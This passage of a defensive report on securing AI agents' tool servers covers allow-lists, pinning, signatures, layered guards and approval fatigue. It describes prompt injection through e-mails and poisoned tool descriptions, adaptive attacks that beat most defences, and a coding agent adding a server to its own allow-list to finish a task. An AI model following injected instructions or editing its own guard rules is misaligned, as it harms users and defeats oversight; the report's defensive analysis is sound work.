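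Code that is frozen to keep out malicious releases also misses security fixes, as Corelight's 40 outdated packages showed. NIST described the same problem in 2015. If administrators don't add new hashes promptly, updated software may stop working, and if they don't remove old ones, software with known flaws can keep running.

A waiting period reduces the conflict. In IT Brew's *Developer tips*, Guillaume Valadon of the security company GitGuardian recommends that organisations hold new package versions for 24 to 72 hours before staff can install them, by which time most malicious releases would be gone. In the three-hour example above, none of the 20 computers would have received the malicious version. The wait also delays fixes, so an administrator needs a way to let urgent ones through.

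### What hashes and signatures leave open

Even a correct hash covers only the files used to compute it. Apollo GraphQL, a software company, publishes an MCP server that can load its tools from local files or from collections stored elsewhere. Lawrence (2026), in *Where Apollo MCP Server Stands on the OWASP MCP Top 10*, warns that users need to repeatedly review any of these sources that can update while the server is running. The server program and its hash could stay the same while the agent received different tools. An office using such a server would also have to pin the files that define its tools.

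Signatures have the opposite weakness, because they can admit new code that seems to come from the right source. IT Brew reports research by the security company Endor Labs on an attack in which one stolen publishing token led to 633 malicious package versions on npm. The malware used valid provenance markers, which are records meant to show where a package came from. A rule that accepted anything with valid provenance could have let these versions in. A list of hashes would have blocked them, because nobody had approved those files.

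This supports NIST's advice to use both attributes, but many publishers don't make that possible. Lawrence says Apollo signs its program for macOS and supplies attestations for its containers. She tells Linux and Windows users to build the program themselves from a pinned commit and record where it came from. A company that uses all three operating systems would have to check the same server in different ways, and a small office would probably choose the container.

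### Servers that are malicious from the start

Hashes, lock files and stored tool definitions help a host detect changes, which is useful only if the approved version was safe. OX Security's later study suggests that malicious components are often already unsafe when they are approved.

OX analysed 542,207 open-source components between July and October 2026 for its *Plug and Pray* report. They came from npm, the Python Package Index, MCP servers and agent skills (written instructions that an agent loads). According to Infosecurity Magazine, OX could identify a source owner for 70% of MCP servers and 93% of npm packages. It also found that 67% ran on infrastructure the publisher controlled, where outsiders couldn't verify the code, and that 82% were malicious in their first observed version.

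The magazine's account doesn't make clear what each percentage is a share of. The 82% makes sense only as a share of the components OX judged malicious, since otherwise four-fifths of everything it examined would be malicious. The 70% and 67% could refer to all the MCP servers in the study or only to the suspicious ones. In the latter case, they are weak evidence about the servers an office is likely to approve.

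A server that is malicious when the office approves it will pass a later check because it hasn't changed. Change detection could therefore help with at most the other 18% of malicious components in OX's sample. To stop the 82%, somebody has to notice the problem before approving the server.

This favours spending more effort on the first review, but change detection is still necessary. If 100 malicious servers were divided in the same way, 82 would be malicious from the start and 18 would turn malicious later. If reviewers caught 90% of the 82, about eight would get onto the list, along with all 18 of the others, which were harmless when reviewed. About 70% of the malicious servers on the list would then be ones that changed after approval, and only later checks could catch them.

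The 82% figure may also be too high. "First observed" means the first version OX saw, so a server that turned malicious before OX began watching it could count as malicious from the start. Researchers may also find it easier to spot a crude malicious server than a trusted one that changes slightly after a year.

The figure also counts components rather than victims. A server that builds up users before turning malicious can do more harm than dozens that nobody installs. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reports that attackers copied existing AI skills and added code to steal credentials later. Zenity Labs, which investigated them, found one family with 1.7 million downloads. The security company Bishop Fox cites the MCP server `postmark-mcp` as a package that turned malicious after a clean history. It recommends reviewing a package before adopting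 it, pinning its version, and reviewing it again before each update.

OX sells software security products, and its chief executive used the study to call for a new model of software trust. That doesn't make the study's counts wrong, but to check them, other researchers would need OX's definition of "malicious" and its list of components.

### Being listed and being vetted

A public marketplace can look like a list of approved tools even when nobody has examined its contents. *Malicious Claude Code Extension Served in Cursor Supply Chain Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reported in early November 2026 that an attacker had published a malicious Claude Code extension in the marketplace for Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. The extension collected information about the user's machine and tried to open a reverse SSH tunnel, an outgoing connection that an attacker can use to get back into the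 machine.

The extension's listing showed that the marketplace offered it, but not that anyone had found it safe. An organisation that approved everything in the marketplace would have approved the extension. The incident doesn't show how many other listings were malicious, and an extension isn't necessarily a tool server, but an organisation could make the same mistake with a registry of tool servers.

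OX Security reports that in its test, 9 of 11 MCP marketplaces accepted a malicious server without review, and only GitHub's managed registry blocked it. GitHub can therefore vet submissions to its public registry carefully even though its registry-based control still matches servers only by name or ID. Vetting affects how sound the original decision is, while matching determines whether the host applies that decision to the right code. An administrator needs both, because an exact hash of a program that nobody has read is no evidence that the program is safe.

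Docker combines the two in its catalogue of MCP servers. It pins servers to particular commits, and each update arrives as a separate proposal. Two AI coding agents, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, examine the changes and label the risk, and a person decides whether to accept the update. Docker acknowledges that the reviewing agents become untrustworthy when they read untrusted code, since an attacker can write text aimed at them.

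Security scanners disagree widely, so a scan may not be an adequate substitute for reading a server's code. Schipper (2026), in *MCP server security scores are review prompts, not verdicts*, discusses *Rethinking MCP Security*, a July study of 64,611 servers. The study found that existing scanners flagged 96.89% of servers as risky, and concluded that these signals were unreliable. Schipper's own scanner puts 63% of servers in its lowest risk band. He warns that scanners almost never show when nobody has read a server's source code.

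A scanner that flags nearly everything gives the office little help in choosing what to review, and if it passes most servers, the office may mistake a lack of warnings for an inspection. The office should therefore record what was checked alongside each list entry, including the date, the version and whether the reviewer could see the running code. For the remote scanning server, the office might record only that a reviewer read the tool's description and tested it with two harmless invoices.

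### Measuring how often a match misleads

None of these studies shows how often an organisation's allow-list admits harmful code. OX sampled public components, most of which a given organisation will never use, and Corelight measured changes without assessing how many were harmful.

A useful study would start with a random sample of entries from the allow-lists of many organisations. For local servers, researchers would record a hash of every file and package at approval and again at each start. For remote servers, they would save the tool definitions and ask the publishers for deployment records or attestations, because the host can't observe the code. They would then examine the differences and estimate two shares:

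- *b*, the share of approved servers that were already malicious at approval
- *c*, the share of the remaining servers that became malicious while their entries still matched

The total share of entries that admit malicious code is *b* + (1 − *b*)*c*. If *b* is 1% and *c* is 3%, the total is about 4%, and roughly three-quarters of it comes from later changes. An organisation with those results would gain more from pinning and signatures than from a longer first review. If the values were reversed, the longer review would help more.

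The researchers would also need to report results separately for each attribute in the ranking, since *c* should be much lower for a hash than for a package name. They should weight the results by how often agents call each server and what data it can reach, because one malicious mail server could do more damage than ten malicious weather servers. They would also need a separate count of flaws that nobody has fixed, or frozen servers would look safer than they are.

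## How much protection several layers give together

A server can match its entry on the allow-list and still run code that nobody at the organisation has reviewed, so most organisations will want other guards as well. Partial guards would be much easier to justify if several cheap ones together protected almost as well as full verification. That depends on how many attacks each guard misses and, even more, on whether the guards miss the same attacks.

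### Independent and shared misses

Suppose the office has three guards, and each misses 20% of attacks. If the misses are independent, the second guard misses a fifth of the attacks that got past the first, and the third misses a fifth of the rest:

0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008, or 0.8%

Now suppose that half of each guard's misses are the same attacks. These shared misses make up 10% of all attacks, and every one of them gets through. Each guard also misses another 10% of all attacks, which come from the remaining 90%, so it misses one in nine of those. If these other misses are independent, the total share that gets through is:

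0.1 + 0.9 × (1/9)³ ≈ 0.1 + 0.0012, or about 10.1%

That is more than twelve times as many attacks as in the first case, although each guard is as good as before. A fourth guard with the same blind spot would lower the total only from 10.12% to 10.01%. A much weaker guard that misses half of all attacks, but does so independently of the other three, would lower it to about 5.1%.

Several layers can miss the same attack when it uses a permitted server, tool and destination. The e-mail from the earlier example, which tells the assistant to pass scanned contracts to `read_pages`, would get past the server list, the tool list and the sandbox, even though all three work as designed.

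For two guards, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give a general formula. If the guards miss shares p₁ and p₂ of attacks, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, the share that gets past both is:

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

With no correlation, only the first term remains. Any two of the three guards with shared misses would together let through 11.1% of attacks, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.44. The second guard is still worth having, because one guard alone would let through 20%, but it helps much less than the 4% from simply multiplying the miss rates would suggest.

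### How often guards miss the same attacks

Security guides routinely recommend layered defenses. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026), for instance, calls for "multiple independent controls at different layers". Researchers have only recently begun to measure whether such controls are independent.

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, compared a set of fixed rules with four language models acting as judges. The rules were 174 text patterns for dangerous actions, so they worked more like a deny-list than an allow-list. Each guard read actions an agent might propose, such as a command to delete a database, and decided whether to block them. The test had 1,119 actions, 560 of which a guard should block.

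| Pair of guards | Each misses alone | Both miss, if independent | Both missed in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and one judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Two judges | 10.5% each | 1.1% | 5.2% |

The rules and the judge together let through almost exactly as many harmful actions as multiplying their miss rates predicts, but the two judges together let through nearly five times as many as predicted. When Yang combined three judges from one vendor, 26 of the 560 harmful actions got past all of them. If the judges' misses had been independent, about one would have.

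Yang also calculates how many independent layers would protect as well as each stack. The formula is ln(J)/ln(g), where J is the share of harmful actions that gets past the whole stack and g is the geometric mean of the separate miss rates. If a referral to a human counts as a miss, two judges protected as well as 1.2 to 1.4 independent layers, and the rules plus one judge as well as about 1.9 to 2.1. Using a second judge from a different company made little difference. A judge from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, overlapped with the others about as much as they overlapped with each other.

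These results support combining different kinds of guard, but each guard also has to cover the relevant kinds of action. The rules did not cover cloud services and missed 46 of the 87 actions involving them. Adding cloud rules cut the rules' overall miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1% but did not improve the stack, because the judges already caught everything the new rules caught. Testing the rules alone would therefore have overstated the benefit of the new ones.

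The rules' good results may not carry over to other settings. The rules' developers had used two of the three sets of test actions to improve them. In the main test, Yang found no detectable connection between the rules' misses and the judges', but could not show statistically that they were independent. On another team's collection of risky code, the rules missed 431 of 558 cases, the judges missed 336 to 407, and their misses overlapped more than in the main test.

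One judge referred 47 of the 560 harmful actions to a person instead of blocking them. Five of Yang's conclusions changed depending on whether referrals counted as catches. An office should count a referral as a catch only if somebody will read the request, and people who see too many requests may stop reading them.

### When attackers adapt

Yang used a fixed set of actions, with no attacker trying to get around the guards. A real attacker can try something else after each refusal. In the three-guard example, an attacker who learns which 10% of attacks all the guards miss can use only those and succeed every time.

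*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes work by Nasr and colleagues, who attacked twelve defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (attempts to make a model break its safety rules). They adapted their attacks to each defence and got past most of them more than 90% of the time, although the original reports for many of them gave near-zero attack success rates. *AutoDojo* (2026) tested ten defences for agents in a similar way. One of them, a classifier built to detect prompt injection, blocked every fixed attack on GPT-4o-mini, but 28% of the adaptive attacks succeeded. Some defences that restricted the system around the model still helped.

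Persistence helps attackers too. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) quotes Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.5, a 2025 model, in coding environments. Attackers succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If the attempts had been independent, the last two figures would have been about 38% and 99%, so some targets must have resisted repeated attempts. Even so, an office can't rely on a guard that most attackers get past within a hundred attempts.

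Alotaibi and Ahmed tested a stack of seven safeguards around two older chat models, with attackers who knew which defence they faced. Nearly all the protection came from one safeguard, a separate model that screens requests and answers. Attacks on the main model succeeded 74% of the time without safeguards and 3% of the time with the screening model alone. Another safeguard reduced the rate to 65%, and the other five made no measurable difference. The screening model was weaker against a second type of attack, which got past it 19% of the time with a thirtieth of the search budget.

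Testing each safeguard separately made the stack look better than it was. Wherever the data allowed a clear comparison, more attacks got past the assembled stack than the separate tests had predicted. The stack also refused 83% of harmless test prompts, compared with a predicted 60%. Such predictions fail partly because the safeguards run in sequence, and some change what the next one receives. The tests used chat models rather than tool-using agents, but an office has the same reason to test its guards together.

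Guards did better when the attacker's text could not influence their decisions. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) reports more than 20,000 adaptive attacks on nine set-ups for protecting secrets. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. A filter in ordinary code, which checked each answer before the user received it, let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. A program can probably recognise a known secret more easily than confidential information in a payroll sheet, so the office shouldn't expect the same result.

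*Think Twice Before You Act* (2026) tested a defence called Tool-Guard against poisoned tool descriptions. Tool-Guard runs its checks with a language model that does not read the poisoned descriptions. The attack success rate stayed in the low single digits of percent, and it was zero when attackers reworded the descriptions to get past the checks.

None of these tests measures the miss rate of the office's own set of guards. They suggest that the office should spend less on a third AI judge and more on guards that an attacker cannot persuade. It should also look for attacks that all its guards would permit.

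### Seven guards on the office assistant

Suppose the office now wants the assistant to send replies as well as draft them, so it adds `send` to the mail server's tool list. The mail server runs on its provider's machines, and the scanning server runs on the office's own computer. The office uses seven guards:

- The server list admits only these two servers.
- The tool list permits `search`, `draft` and `send` on the mail server, and `read_pages` on the scanning server.
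- The host pins every tool definition, and the scanning server's installed packages, by comparing them with stored digests.
- The host checks a publisher's signature where one exists.
- A sandbox limits the scanning server to the scans folder and the text-recognition company.
- A person approves every outgoing message, because nobody can take it back afterwards.
- The host logs every call and every refusal.

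The table shows how these guards handle the five threats from the start of the report. "Stops" means the guard blocks the attack in the column. "Narrows" means it blocks some versions or limits the damage.

| Guard | Malicious server that isn't listed | Tool changed after approval | Description poisoned after approval | Instructions hidden in an e-mail | Leak by a trusted tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
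| Server list | Stops | Misses | Misses | Narrows | Misses |
| Tool list | Narrows | Misses | Narrows | Narrows | Misses |
| Pinning | Misses | Narrows | Stops | Misses | Misses |
| Signature, where one exists | Narrows | Narrows | Narrows | Misses | Misses |
| Confinement | Narrows | Narrows | Narrows | Narrows | Narrows |
| Human approval | Misses | Misses | Narrows | Narrows | Misses |
| Log | Misses | Misses | Misses | Misses | Misses |

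The log doesn't block anything, but it can help the office find out afterwards what happened. It won't record what a malicious program does outside its tool calls.

Pinning only partly protects against the second threat because the host can compare the scanning server's files but never sees the mail provider's code. The result in the signature row depends on whether the office admits unsigned servers. If it does, an attacker can leave out the signature and only has to get past the other guards.

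Protection is weakest in the last column. None of the seven guards would stop a payroll sheet in the scans folder from reaching the text-recognition company. Confinement would block a leak only if it went to an unlisted address, as the tests of germline execution showed.

Another list wouldn't fix this column. The office could label its documents so that the host doesn't send payroll data, or have a person approve each scan before it leaves the building. It could also install text-recognition software on its own computer and remove the outside destination. The last option is somewhat less convenient, but nobody has to classify documents or read prompts.

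Research on agent security has similar gaps. The survey that recommends independent layers sorts threats into a grid of 28 cells, by the part of the system they affect and how long they take to unfold. It found no defences for seven of them.

### Five rules for combining guards

The guards can still fail if the host applies them in the wrong place or at the wrong time. For each call, the office's host could work through these steps:

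```
1. Is the server on the list?                    If not, refuse.
2. Is the tool on that server's list?            If not, refuse.
3. Does the definition match the pinned copy?    If not, refuse.
4. Is there a valid signature or exception?      If not, refuse.
5. Are the inputs within the tool's limits?      If not, refuse.
6. Is the action irreversible?                   If so, ask a person.
7. Log the call and send it.
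```

If the host refuses, it logs the reason and stops. It also runs the first four checks when it connects to a server and before it passes any tool descriptions to the model.

Every call should pass through one enforcement point. Otherwise an agent that can't use a tool through the host might reach the same server another way, for example by running a command. But one programming mistake at that point could disable several guards at once. InfoQ's *Securing MCP in Production* argues for enforcement beyond the gateway, the central program many companies place between their agents and tool servers. In the office, the operating system enforces the sandbox, so the sandbox keeps working even if the host's checks fail. A malicious local program can also open files without going through the host.

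Exact checks that take little compute should run first. The host can then refuse an unlisted server before its description reaches the model and influences it. Any AI judge the office adds later would also receive a smaller amount of hostile text, and the person approving messages wouldn't have to review calls that a simple comparison could have refused.

A call should go ahead only if every guard allows it. Otherwise, a valid signature could override a missing list entry, or a manipulated AI judge could permit a forbidden tool. However, mistaken refusals add up under this rule. If three guards each wrongly refuse 5% of legitimate calls independently, together they refuse about 14%. The office should measure how often the whole set blocks normal work, and correct the guard that causes the most mistaken refusals instead of letting another guard overrule it.

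The host should repeat the checks at each call, because a server can turn harmful after passing the first one. *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), guidance from the US National Security Agency, describes a demonstration in which researchers connected a malicious server to an assistant that already used a trusted WhatsApp server. The malicious server showed a harmless description when the user installed it and switched to a harmful one after its second use. The assistant then exposed the user's messages through the trusted server.

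Metere's host rechecks a server's clearance before each tool call, so a server can't rely indefinitely on an old approval. The recheck would catch an expired key, for example, but not a rewritten description, so the office also needs to compare the description with the pinned copy.

The agent must not be able to edit the rules. A coding agent that can write to the host's configuration file might add a server to the list to follow an injected instruction, or because the list kept it from finishing its task. Metere locks the trust root at startup for a similar reason. The simplest solution for the office is to keep the lists, pins and exceptions under an administrator's account and run the agent under an account that can't change them.

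### Unsigned servers alongside signed ones

An office that adopts these rules today will have some servers whose publishers sign and many whose publishers don't. It can add slower verification one server at a time while the lists protect it.

The two editions of Metere's product show how to start. When a server's signed document fails a check, the open edition only warns, while the stricter one refuses to connect. Both editions appear to refuse any tool that isn't on the tool list.

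The same division makes sense for the office. The administrator can enforce the server and tool lists from the first day, because he or she knows what they should permit. Signature checks can start in warn-only mode for a few weeks, which gives little protection but logs which servers fail. The administrator can then contact those publishers, write exceptions or find replacements before enforcing the signature checks too.

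For a server that publishes no attestation, such as Google's mail server, Metere uses a locally signed stand-in. His company signs a manifest for the connector between its product and Google's server. A separate entry records the server's address, the clearance it needs and the tools the agent may use. The host accepts these in place of a clearance document from Google and can skip the usual clearance check, but it still logs that it allowed the connection. If Google later publishes a clearance document, the host can check that instead.

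The stand-in shows who approved the connection and prevents undetected edits to the manifest. But Google hasn't signed anything, so the stand-in adds no evidence about who wrote the tools or what code Google runs. An administrator could easily misunderstand "signed" beside the mail server, so the host should display "approved locally" instead.

The office could write its own stand-in for the mail server like this, and sign it with its own key:

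```json
{
  "server": "https://mail.example.com/mcp",
  "publisherAttestation": "none",
  "tools": ["search", "draft", "send"],
  "highestData": "internal",
  "approval": ["send"],
  "approvedBy": "office administrator",
  "expires": "2027-04-30"
}
```

The entry also sets tighter limits than a signed server might need. The office lets the mail server handle only internal data, requires a person to approve each `send`, and permits no other tool. For an unsigned local server, the office could allow access to only one folder and block network connections. These limits reduce what an impostor or an intruder could do, though they don't make up for the missing signature.

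Every exception should have an expiry date, because temporary exceptions otherwise tend to become permanent. In this example, the date falls a month after the next MCP specification is due, so the administrator can check whether the mail provider has started to sign anything. If nobody renews the exception, the host refuses the server. The host should warn the administrator a few weeks before the expiry date, because otherwise the office may not notice the expiry until its mail stops working.

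Metere's product lets the administrator set an expiry date for a signing key, but Metere lists expiry dates for individual signed documents as future work. A stand-in could therefore stay valid for as long as its key does, even if nobody looked at the server again.

### What the NSA and the Coalition for Secure AI advise

Two detailed guides published in 2026 recommend many of the same guards. *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Security*, published in January by the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, covers nearly 40 threats in 12 categories. The NSA issued its guidance in May.

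| Guard | NSA | Coalition for Secure AI |
|---|---|---|
| Server list | Choose maintained projects and use a registry for internal servers | Keep a list of approved servers with documented security reviews |
| Signatures | Sign messages, with expiry times and protection against replay | Verify signed server code before installation |
| Attestation | No specific advice | Run servers in protected hardware and check what they run |
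| Confinement | Sandbox tools and filter outgoing connections | Sandbox servers, and don't rely on containers alone |
| Human approval | Warns that servers can change without new approval | Keep confirmation prompts on, with settings that ordinary users can't change |
| Log | Record exact inputs, identities and, where feasible, hashes of results | Record the tool, its inputs and the prompt that led to the call |

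The NSA's advice is more useful for leaks through permitted destinations. It recommends grouping tools by the sensitivity of the data they handle, so that a tool for public information can't reach confidential records. It also prefers local servers for private data. If the office followed this advice, it would keep payroll sheets out of the scans folder and might run the text recognition itself.

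The NSA's advice on logs would also fill a gap in Metere's design. Metere's four types of log entry cover allowed connections, refused connections, connections with a warning, and refused tool calls, but not permitted tool calls. If the assistant sent a payroll sheet through `read_pages`, those entries would show that the scanning server had connected but not what it received. The NSA advises recording every call with its exact inputs. That log would itself contain confidential material, so the office would need to restrict who can read it.

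The two guides differ on how much to rely on a central gateway. The Coalition recommends one for logging and other common functions, so that each server doesn't need its own version. The NSA says proxies able to inspect MCP messages are still immature and urges caution, especially with sensitive data. An office can follow both by using a gateway for logs and ordinary network rules, while the host and the operating system continue to enforce the lists and sandboxes.

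The Coalition is much stricter about signatures. It says organisations must verify signed code before they install any MCP server and must block unsigned code from running. It also tells them to run servers and clients in protected hardware. This would give better assurance than the office's exceptions, but an organisation that followed it literally would lose many of the servers its staff use today. One of the paper's four leads is from Intel, which makes such hardware, although the security argument doesn't depend on Intel's products.

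Neither guide describes a system of expiring exceptions. The Coalition's comes closest, with regular re-certification of approved servers and automatic retirement of outdated ones. A small office could give every list entry a review date, with an earlier date for unsigned servers. Reviewing the mail server might take ten minutes, because the administrator can only compare the tool definitions, read the provider's security notices and decide whether the assistant still needs `send`.

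## When partial guards create false confidence

The office's seven guards will stop some attacks, but they may also change how people use the assistant. An employee who knows that an administrator approved every server may read the assistant's requests less carefully. A manager who hears that the assistant is now "locked down" may connect it to the payroll system. Critics of partial guards argue that reactions like these can add more risk than the guards remove. Supporters reply that blocking some attacks is better than blocking none, as long as nobody exaggerates what the guards do.

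The critics' argument combines four mechanisms:

- People read a label as a wider promise than the check behind it supports.
- They give the agent more access because a guard exists.
- The guard is off where they think it is on.
- The organisation postpones a stronger fix because the weaker one seems good enough.

The evidence is much better for some of these than for others, and a remedy for one may do nothing about the rest.

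### Labels that people read too broadly

MCP's annotations are risk labels that a server attaches to its own tools. A host may skip the confirmation prompt for any tool that a trusted server has marked `readOnlyHint: true`. According to Model Context Protocol, the most common use of annotations today is deciding when to ask for confirmation. If a mail server marked `delete` as read-only, a host that accepted the label would let the agent delete messages without confirmation.

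During the original review, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, asked how a client could use an annotation it couldn't trust. Basil Hosmer argued that clients should ignore every annotation from an untrusted server. The compromise was to call each annotation a hint and let each host decide how much weight to give it. The maintainers say that annotations "aren't enforcement" and recommend network controls or a sandbox to anyone who needs a guarantee.

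This would work well if hosts distinguished between trusted and untrusted servers, but the maintainers report that most clients treat any installed server as trusted. Once an employee has installed a server, an unchecked claim can switch off a prompt.

A policy written by an administrator can have the same weakness. Docker's *MCP access policies*, a guide to controlling tool servers through Docker's gateway, includes a sample rule that permits any call on an approved server to a tool whose `readOnly` value is true. The rule would let through a `delete` tool mislabelled as read-only, and the same page warns that these values are only advisory. An administrator who copied the sample might believe that the agent can't change anything in the mailbox. A list of permitted tool names avoids this problem because the office writes the list itself.

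The maintainers suggest asking whether each proposed annotation is a hint or a contract. If an annotation is useful only when it is true, they want the authorization layer, the transport or the runtime to enforce it. By that standard, a host that skips a prompt because of a read-only annotation is treating a hint as a contract.

Web users have misread a similar label, the HTTPS padlock, for decades. Browsers began showing it in the 1990s. It means only that TLS protects the connection, so a dishonest shop can have one too.

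In *It builds trust with the customers* (2022), Google researchers von Zezschwitz, Chen and Stark reported that 89% of 1,880 people surveyed online had misconceptions about the padlock's meaning. But only 23% to 44% referred to it when asked to judge a site's trustworthiness, so people who misunderstood the padlock didn't necessarily rely on it. Because the survey used a hypothetical purchase, it can't show how many people the padlock has led into a fraudulent shop.

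According to Chromium Blog's *An Update on the Lock Icon* (2023), Google redesigned the padlock in 2016 after finding that many users misunderstood it, but in 2021 research only 11% of participants understood its precise meaning. By then, nearly all phishing sites used HTTPS and so displayed the padlock too. Carroll's *Do you know what the padlock icon on your web browser means?* describes research in which only 5% of UK adults understood the padlock.

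Google therefore decided to replace the padlock with an icon that people associate with settings in Chrome 117, due in September 2023. Chrome still warns users when a connection is not secure. The change also reflected how common HTTPS had become. In 2013, only 14% of the million most popular sites supported it, so a padlock marked something unusual. By 2023, HTTPS carried over 95% of page loads in Chrome on Windows, so a warning about the exceptions was more informative than a padlock.

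The office could apply the same idea to its tool servers. A note beside the mail server that reads "unsigned" or "can send messages outside the company" would show employees where to be careful. An "approved" badge beside every server would give them very little information, because the host loads only approved servers.

### More access because a guard exists

Risk compensation means responding to a safety measure by taking more risk. The usual example is a driver who goes faster when wearing a seat belt. An office that connected payroll to its AI assistant because the assistant has an allow-list would be doing the same.

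People don't always react this way. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, a 2024 paper that tests language models for human biases, summarises a 2000 review by Hedlund that found risk compensation in some settings but not in others. Whether people compensated depended on how visible the measure was, how much effect they thought it had, whether they had a reason to change their behaviour, and how much control they had over the situation. An allow-list that runs in the background should therefore cause less compensation than one that a manager announces to the whole company. But people have a strong motive to compensate in either case, because an agent with more access can do more work.

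The effect can be large in physical work. The World Economic Forum's *Risk Compensation* describes a virtual-reality experiment in which roofers' risk-taking at a simulated height of six metres rose by 55% when they wore full safety gear. An office worker approving a tool call faces no such physical danger, so this figure is a poor guide to how much an allow-list would change behaviour.

Studies of computer security have produced weaker evidence. In *Risk Compensation in Home-User Computer Security Behavior*, Pearman, Kumar and colleagues (2016) asked whether people with antivirus software behaved less safely in other ways. They used over a year of monitoring data from more than 200 Windows users' computers and a survey of 249 people. Users with antivirus software were not significantly more likely to have turned off operating-system updates or to report delaying or declining software updates.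 Some survey answers did suggest compensation. One participant felt that antivirus software was necessary because working online meant visiting many websites they did not fully trust.

The only significant difference was that people with antivirus software were more likely to have had viruses. This could mean that the software made them careless, but people may also install it because they have had a virus. The findings were preliminary, and a larger sample might have detected a smaller effect on updates.

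Jardine (2020) surveyed 1,072 people and found that users of commercial antivirus software were more likely to report a security incident in the past year. The difference remained after he corrected for the possibility that incidents had led people to buy the software. He suggests new security technology can sometimes make outcomes worse in the short run and have little or no effect in the long run. But users may also notice more incidents because the software alerts them, and a survey can't fully separate noticing an attack from suffering one.

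Surveys of people who use agents have produced mixed results. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an interview and survey study of software practitioners, found that how closely people monitor an agent depends on how risky the task feels, how much they trust the agent, and how tired or busy they are. A guard that makes a task feel safer could therefore lead people to monitor the agent less.

In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. They compared how much autonomy developers gave agents in each of 11 activities with whether they used each of ten safeguards, and none of the 110 comparisons was significant. They note that developers who granted more autonomy did not make up for it with more safeguards. The result also gives no sign that developers with more safeguards granted more autonomy, the pattern risk compensation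 would predict.

However, the developers' answers fit the critics' concern. When Wu and colleagues asked what would make them grant agents more autonomy, more than half of the responses called for agents that are bounded, observable or reversible. Many developers would evidently let an agent do more if it had a limit, which would be sensible if the limit worked but dangerous if it covered less than they thought.

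### An experiment with standing rules

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes the closest experiment to an allow-list. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, each supervised a simulated assistant through the same day of 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass.

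One group approved or refused every action. A second group saw only the actions that a language model had referred to them. Participants in the third group first set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and reading private data.

| Group | People | Unrequested actions that went ahead | Prompts per person |
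|---|---|---|---|
| Decided on every action | 34 | 40% | 18.0 |
| Model referred some actions | 44 | 46% | 10.0 |
| Set standing rules | 35 | 60% | 10.9 |

After statistical adjustment, the people with standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less of the unrequested activity than those who decided on every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). The difference from the second group was smaller and was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

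The extra harm came mainly from people approving prompts, not from the rules themselves. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them later as prompts. People approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in this group. When prompted about an unrequested action, people with standing rules approved it 66.8% of the time, compared with 40.3% in the group that decided on every action.

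Those two approval rates are not directly comparable, because participants who chose "never" for some actions were no longer prompted about them. The people who still saw prompts may have been more permissive. But this can't explain the whole difference, since the 60% in the table counts every unrequested action, including those that a "never" rule blocked.

Participants in all three groups reported a high sense of control, with no reliable difference between them. This counts against the idea that writing rules made people feel safe, which Yan does not claim. The groups also differed in several ways at once, and every group had some guard. Yan recruited some of the people with standing rules later, without random assignment, although the result was similar among the first participants, whom the software had assigned at random. The session took about 11 minutes and put no real money or messages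 at risk.

None of these studies measures the effects of giving an organisation's agents an allow-list of servers or tools. Unlike Yan's rules, an administrator's list refuses unlisted tools outright instead of asking the employee, so Yan's results are better evidence of the risks of "ask" rules than of allow-lists. All the private-data actions in the experiment were unrequested, so "never" would have blocked them without stopping any useful work, but only 10 of the 35 participants chose it.

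### When people approve almost everything

The office also relies on a person to approve each outgoing message. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes approval fatigue, in which people who click "approve" many times stop paying close attention to what they approve.

Early in 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users approved 93% of prompts, according to Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion*. In August, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the figure at 97%. A high approval rate proves little by itself, because most requests are probably harmless. But users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents, so they do object when a decision seems worth their attention.

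An experiment in the same announcement gives stronger evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company and did not tell them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session but fell to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

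The testers worked in a test environment, so they had less to lose than with their own code. Anthropic also used the results to support replacing most prompts with an automated check, which it sells as part of its product. That check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands. The testers refused only six that it allowed, so using both would have blocked 943, raising the block rate by about half a percentage point.

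A person who approves five outgoing e-mails a day may review them much more reliably than a developer who answers hundreds of approval prompts. The office should therefore reserve approvals for actions such as `send` and use its tool list to decide routine cases.

In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 64% of the 203 developers reported often approving at least one kind of agent action without close review. Even among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% did. A manager therefore can't assume that a developer who reviews code carefully also checks the agent's commands.

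Prompts can also be hard to judge, even for an attentive user. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, users had let the agent act without prompts. In 31, the prompt didn't give the user enough information. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but the script can contain any code. People chose to report these cases, so they don't show how often prompts fail.

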